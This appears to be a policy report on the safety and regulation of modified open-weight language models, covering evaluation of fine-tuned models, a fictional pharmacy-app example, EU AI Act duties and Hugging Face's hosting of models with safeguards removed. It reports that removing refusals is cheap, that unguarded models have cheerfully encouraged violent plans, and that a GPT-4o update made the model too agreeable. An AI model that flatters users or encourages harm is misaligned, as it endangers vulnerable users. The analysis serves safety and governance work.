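Reports of harm from chatbots often give no evidence about whether the model had been modified. WXXI News mentions parents who accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, and people who used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone had modified those models. It also mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, but the model is unknown and the claim may be false. These cases show why chatbot safety matters, but not how much modification adds to the danger. The evidence on modification comes mainly from tests of models, which don't show how often users come to harm.

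In health conversations, dangerous answers are often responses to innocent questions. A model that refuses every harmful request on a benchmark could still injure a user by wrongly saying that two medicines are safe together. Refusing can also be the wrong response in a crisis, such as when someone mentions suicidal thoughts and the model replies "I can't help with that." A repair that only strengthens refusals could therefore improve a model's safety score while making it worse at these conversations.

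Protecting minors depends heavily on safeguards outside the model's weights. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the consumer site's system prompt was enough to eliminate failures in long child-safety conversations. A company that replaces such a prompt with its own, or a teenager who runs a model at home, can't count on that protection. The product also has to handle age checks, since a model can only guess a user's age from the conversation. A company that serves teenagers could start with OpenAI's ready-made policies for content classifiers, then test its complete app with conversations typical of teenagers.

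Companion apps add the risk that users come to depend on a character. Their makers want the character to be warm and keep the conversation going, and training for those qualities may also make it agree too readily. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US government, told NPR that some models without guardrails respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement. He worries about users with no other social contact. Hunter had seen the models do this, but his account does not establish how often it affects people.

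Even a developer's own update can make a model too agreeable, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did before the company withdrew it. The maker of a downloadable companion couldn't withdraw a faulty version in the same way, because copies would already be on people's computers. Dependence on a companion develops over weeks, so single questions can't measure it. A deployer would need to look at how long and how often users talk to the companion, whether they withdraw from other people, and how the companion responds when they want to stop.

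### Actions and familiar names

A model uses a tool by writing a structured request, such as the name of a booking function and a date. Ordinary software then carries out the request. OpenAI's service can train a model to write such requests, but none of its 13 safety categories covers the effects of carrying them out. A model with no offensive output could still cancel the wrong appointment or send a private message to the wrong person.

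The deployer can prevent many of these mistakes in the software that carries out the requests. It can limit the model's tools, ask the user to confirm anything that costs money or is hard to undo, and log every action. If these controls run outside the model and the model can't change them, they still work even when fine-tuning weakens its refusals.

People may also trust a modified model because they know the name of the original. A company could truthfully advertise that its app uses a well-known model even though that model's developer ran its safety tests on different weights. Users can't reliably identify the model by asking the chatbot. Microsoft tells its customers that a model's answer about its own version may be right, but only by chance. In an older version of its guidance, Microsoft notes that a developer can also fine-tune a model to give a chosen answer.

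Microsoft's customers can look up which model they are running, but people who use the apps those customers build can't. An app maker could tell its users which model it started from, what it changed and which tests it ran on the finished version.

### What modification is good for

Many modifications have a clear practical benefit. OpenAI's *Model optimization* explains that fine-tuning can make a model follow a format consistently, or teach a smaller and cheaper model to do one task well. Fine-tuning also lets a company train on sensitive data without including examples in every request. OpenAI lists medical diagnosis based on a patient's history and clinical guidelines as a task suited to one of its training methods.

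Microsoft's *Announcing fine-tuning for customization and support for new models in Azure AI* cites Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, which reported that its fine-tuned version of a small Microsoft model found and corrected pupils' mathematics mistakes better than other models did. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, so it has a reason to choose favourable cases, but the benefit is plausible for such a narrow task. OpenAI notes that careful prompting may be enough. In that case the company can leave the weights unchanged, and the parent model's test results remain much more relevant.

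Modification can also reduce wrongful refusals. A health app that refuses to state the maximum safe dose of a painkiller may leave a carer to guess. But fine-tuning doesn't reliably solve this problem, and it had made it worse in the small Qwen derivatives that Han and Takahashi audited.

Security work provides the best-documented case for a model without a provider's filters. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept the attacker's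 data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face does not mention modifying GLM-5.2, so the released version was apparently good enough. The incident therefore strongly supports keeping a capable open-weight model ready, but only weakly supports removing a model's refusals. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security officer Diana Kelley also recommends a vetted, self-hosted model as a backup. She argues that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way around its safeguards. Anthropic's verification programme for security researchers may partly meet that need, but a company would probably have to get approval before an attack.

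Abliteration.ai's co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, wants defenders to have unrestricted models so they can imitate attackers and keep up with them. Some cybersecurity firms find these models useful for this, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Hunter suggests that police could also use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. But a provider could check who these professionals are before serving them, so their needs don't justify selling the same access to anyone with a web browser. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert who compares the models to sociopaths, expects people to use them for harm.

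Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. His argument is most persuasive for adults who knowingly run such a model on their own computers, although what they do with it may harm other people. It is much less persuasive for a consumer app whose users don't know the safeguards have been removed.

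### Deploy, repair or reject: a worked example

Suppose a company is building an app that answers adults' questions about medicines and minor symptoms and can book appointments with a pharmacist. The company and all its figures are fictional. It first considers a popular merged medical model from a public download site, but rejects it without testing because nobody can tell which models went into it. The developers would have no parent model to compare it with, and most repair methods need one.

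They instead fine-tune a well-documented open-weight model on 20,000 answers written by pharmacists, then compress it to 4 bits so that it runs cheaply on the company's own servers. No outside provider will check this model or filter its conversations.

The developers set a limit for each of five tests before they see any results. They run the tests on the compressed files, using the app's system prompt. Pharmacists and crisis counsellors grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

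| Test | Limit | Parent | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered correctly (500 questions) | At least 85% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
| Dangerous answers about high-risk medicines and symptoms (400 questions) | At most 1% | 3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Crisis conversations handled badly (300 conversations) | At most 1% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Harmless questions refused (300 questions) | At most 10% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
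| Bookings made without the user's agreement (200 conversations) | None | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Fine-tuning has clearly improved the app's main function. It has also raised the rate of badly handled crisis conversations from 2% to 9%, too large a rise to be due to chance. The company can't release this version, but a repair is worth trying because the app now gives more correct answers and its main fault is specific.

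The developers train the model further on crisis conversations written by counsellors, mixed with ordinary questions about medicines. They don't use plain refusals as examples, because a refusal would be a bad answer to someone in crisis. The repaired model handles crises as well as the parent did and keeps nearly all its new skill. It still misses three of the five limits, as the parent did, so restoring the parent's behaviour isn't enough to meet them all.

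The developers deal with the remaining faults without changing the model's weights. Most of the dangerous answers gave a wrong dose or overlooked an interaction between medicines, so the app now takes those facts from a maintained database. When a user mentions symptoms such as chest pain, the app shows fixed emergency advice. The booking software acts only after the user presses a button. If a separate detector finds signs of crisis, it opens a screen with a helpline number and a way to reach a counsellor.

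The detector finds 90% of crisis conversations and misses 10%. If the model handles 2% of the missed conversations badly, the overall failure rate is 0.2%. The rate could be higher because the detector will tend to miss indirect messages, which may also be the ones the model handles worst. If the model fails on 15% of the missed conversations, the overall rate is 1.5%. The developers can't tell from separate tests of the detector and the model which estimate is closer, so they test the complete app on new questions and conversations.

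The app gives no dangerous answers to 400 high-risk questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. It makes no unwanted bookings, and it stays within the limits for correct answers and refusals. It handles one of 300 crisis conversations badly, a rate of 0.3%, but the 95% interval extends to about 1.8%, well above the limit. The developers test another 700 conversations without changing the app and find two more failures. With three failures in 1,000, the interval extends to about 0.9%, so the app now meets every limit.

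The company can reasonably release this version to adults, but it shouldn't offer the app to teenagers, because none of the tests covered them. It should repeat the tests if it changes the model, the compression, the system prompt or the filters, and it needs to be able to switch off the model's answers quickly.

A model that passes can still harm users. If 2,000 users a month start a crisis conversation, a failure rate of 0.3% means about six bad conversations a month, and the true number could be as high as 17. The company might decide this is too many and send every crisis conversation it detects straight to a person, but the detector would still miss some.

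If the repaired model had answered only 82% of ordinary questions correctly, fine-tuning would have made it barely more accurate than the parent model. The company should then have rejected the modified model and tested the parent with the same database, detector and booking controls.

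## Who is responsible for a modified model

An app that answers questions about medicines may involve four parties: the company that trained the parent model, whoever fine-tuned it, the website that distributed the weights, and the company that built the app. If the app gives a dangerous answer, each can blame the others. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among them partly by what they supply. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, and another for AI systems, the products that people build from them. A company may have duties under both.

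Under the rules for models, most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) explains that if a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository. A hobbyist may not be covered, because the rules apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or paid.

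The AI Act requires providers to document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a model's recall and to fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

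### The one-third threshold

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when. The Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

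A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate gives these figures:

| | Operations | Equivalent training tokens |
|---|---|---|
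| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 15 trillion |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |
| Fallback threshold | 3.3 × 10²² | About 690 billion |
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

The fine-tuning run uses 500,000 times less computation than the threshold for becoming a provider. The model has the same number of weights in this run as in the original training run, so the two can be compared by the number of tokens. The modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

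The fallback threshold is for modifiers who can't be expected to know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it. If the parent model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission generally treats models above 10²³ as general-purpose. The table shows this lower threshold, which is still about 70,000 times the computation used in the small fine-tuning run.

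A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new data. The duties are much heavier if the parent model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models.

The threshold appears not to have changed in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models. But the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025, and the figures Mayer Brown reports match the 2025 text. The Commission has said it may change its approach as the technology and the market develop.

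### Whether computation tracks safety

The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough that authorities and customers need new information about it. That is reasonable, but a much smaller modification can also matter, as Wang and colleagues showed in training runs on 1,000 examples. Merging models adds no training computation beyond what was used to train the models being merged. The amount of computation also does not show whether someone used it to repair a model's refusals or to remove them.

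Training computation is also an unreliable guide to how capable a modified model is. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of ways to improve finished models by fine-tuning them or changing the prompts and software around them. Most of the methods improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

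In principle, the Commission could still treat a modification that uses little compute as significant, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer and states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Weakening a model's refusals also does not count as a significant change unless it alters the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk.

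The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. It made the threshold relative because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would apply sooner to people who modify large models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

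Lowering the threshold would improve safety less than it might seem. The 8-billion-weight model in the example is well below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so a modifier who crossed the threshold and published the result under a free and open-source licence would be exempt from the documentation duties. They would have to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data, neither of which would show whether the model still refused harmful requests. The threshold is defensible for assigning paperwork, but it is a poor way to decide which modified models need safety tests.

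### Changes too small to count

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider probably remains responsible, even for a change it did not make. An exception may apply if the modifier markets the model under its own name.

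That reading works badly for open-weight models. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, and the provider can't document a fine-tuning run it doesn't know about. As Orrick notes, this may mean nobody updates the model's documentation, even though new data can give the model different biases and risks.

The guidelines also don't specify whether several small modifications add up. If a company trained the 8-billion-weight model on a trillion new tokens six times, each round would use a fifth of the threshold, but all six together would exceed it. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total. The question is harder when a different person makes each change, as often happens with models on public download sites.

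In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data but the provider trains and keeps the weights, so it can be unclear who modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The threshold applies only to modifications by someone other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider does to its own model, including later fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. If hosted fine-tuning counts as the provider's own work, the provider therefore remains responsible however much training the customer orders.

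### Licences and contracts

A developer can use a contract to settle some questions the Act leaves open. Orrick recommends requiring customers to report modifications promptly, supply documentation and allow audits. The contract can also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do and require the customer to reimburse the developer for any fine caused by the customer's breach.

These terms suit a business customer that signs a contract, but many would be hard to combine with an open-source licence. To keep its exemption from the documentation duties, a developer must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The European Commission would not accept a licence that allows only research use, forbids redistribution or requires further permission once a product reaches a certain number of users. It would accept a requirement to credit the developer or to share modified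 versions on the same terms.

A licence may bar uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. It is less clear whether a licence could forbid people to remove a model's refusals. The Commission's exception covers restrictions on how people use a model, but the Commission defines the right to modify as freedom to alter the model without restrictions. A developer that forbids removing refusals might therefore lose its exemption.

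Many developers' terms already prohibit attempts to get around safety features, according to Williams and colleagues. These terms give a developer grounds to act against a business it can identify, but they are much less useful against an anonymous account that uploads an altered copy.

A licence can also shift duties to a company that hasn't modified anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from its licence, and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. An app maker that overlooks the clause could take on the original developer's duties without having the information to fulfil them.

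### Duties that depend on the product

The AI Act's rules for AI systems depend mainly on what a product is for, so a small modification can have large legal consequences. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CERRE, notes that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider.

Suppose a recruitment firm fine-tunes a general chat model on 10 million tokens so that it can rank job applicants. That is far too little fine-tuning to make the firm the provider of the model. But Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats a ranking tool as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions about candidates. The firm would therefore probably have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, even if the fine-tuning had left the model's refusals intact.

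The draft guidance also treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. Someone who fine-tunes a model for office work therefore has a reason to state in the instructions and sales material that it isn't meant for hiring.

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although the position of public authorities is unclear. A hospital or employer that fine-tunes its model again after that date would need to check whether the change is significant enough for the rules to apply.

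Since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to design them to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. This disclosure doesn't identify the model or show whether anyone has modified it.

### Compensation for harm

The Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act and are not legally binding. They don't determine who must compensate anyone harmed by a modified model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, is a separate law, so staying below the one-third threshold may not protect a modifier from a claim.

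Williams and colleagues also discuss tort law, under which people generally have to take reasonable care not to harm others. They suggest that the risks a modifier creates may be easier to foresee than the original developer's, particularly if the modification is for a specific field. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model for medical advice should foresee that it could recommend a wrong dose. A contract between the developer and the modifier can determine which of them bears the cost.

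Tort law can deal with harms that no regulator predicted, but an injured person would have to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The companies usually hold the evidence. If the modifier never compared its model with the original, there may be no evidence of whether a dangerous answer came from the fine-tuning or from the original model. A careful record of that comparison could protect a modifier as well as help a claimant.

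### What repositories allow

A repository that isn't legally a model's provider can still remove the model. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. The company took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Stokel-Walker questions how the company applies its own content policy to such models.

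Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Transformer nevertheless found one user with more than a dozen LoRA add-ons for an image model, designed to make fake nude images of people in and around politics. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations the year before, but many others were still available, and most of the accounts involved appeared to be active.

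Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. In June 2026 the group tried the most popular image-editing tools on Spaces, a service that lets people run models on Hugging Face's own cloud. Seven of the nine tools undressed a woman in a test picture on request. Of the Spaces the group audited, only 3% checked their output.

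These findings concern image models and mostly come from people looking for violations, so they don't show what share of all uploads breaks the rules. They suggest that Hugging Face often relies on outsiders to find violations. The company has less excuse for this on Spaces, where it could filter the models' output.

Transformer reports that sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in the United States and Britain, and that making them is illegal in Britain and some American states. Neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making such images, though Britain had passed one.

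The EU's Digital Omnibus goes further. It bans placing an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make such images or if it lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. It isn't obvious whether a LoRA file on its own counts as an AI system, since it does nothing until someone attaches it to a model.

### Proposals for regulating modifiers

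Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to guard against harmful modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and tort law.

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against a dangerous modification even if the original developer did nothing. The main objection is that modifiers are numerous and varied, ranging from individuals to multinational companies. Compliance costs would burden small firms most, and regulators would struggle to check so many modifiers. Some modifiers also know too little about the parent model to notice that they have weakened its safeguards.

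Original developers are fewer than modifiers and usually have more money and expertise, but they can't foresee every change. Once the weights are public, they also can't practically vet customers or withdraw access. Strict duties might encourage them to ban all modifications or to store users' conversations for long periods. If the rules applied only to the original developer, it could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that it was not allowed to do itself.

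Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. If modified models still caused enough harm, a narrow rule for modifiers could follow. It would apply only if the parent model was already regulated and the modifier had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable, such as an explicit warning from the original developer. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it.

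Unlike the one-third threshold, this rule would cover someone who uses little compute to remove a model's refusals. But a modifier who never tests a model may not know that its safeguards have weakened, so the rule could give modifiers a reason not to test unless it also required some basic testing. Waiting for evidence of harm is difficult too. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, and they suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

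In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose controlling who can obtain a model. Tier 1 would contain models of limited ability, intended for learning, which anyone could download anonymously. Tier 2 would be for research and development, with registration and monitoring that became stricter as capability rose. Tier 3 would contain the most capable models, whose weights would not be public. Vetted organisations would use them through controlled services that recorded their activity and could cut off their access.

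An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would rate each model on capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The model would be placed in the highest tier indicated by any of these ratings, so a developer could not get a powerful model into Tier 1 by describing it as educational.

Toh and Jain argue that tests of a released model don't carry over to its derivatives, because anyone can remove the safeguards for a few hundred dollars. This is true of tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but tests of its capabilities can carry over, as OpenAI showed by testing maliciously modified copies of gpt-oss.

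Their safety criterion also conflicts with the promise of open access in Tier 1. If testers have shown that a model's safeguards can be removed, the model would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move provisionally to the next tier. None of the models Hossain and colleagues tested withstood tampering, so a strict reading of the criterion could leave almost no models in Tier 1 with full access.

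Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting the most capable models would concentrate power, that weights can leak, and that some developers would publish theirs anyway. The scheme would also have little effect on the fine-tuned models in many ordinary apps, because their base models are small enough to remain downloadable. The case for it is strongest for future models so capable that a single copy without safeguards could do serious damage.
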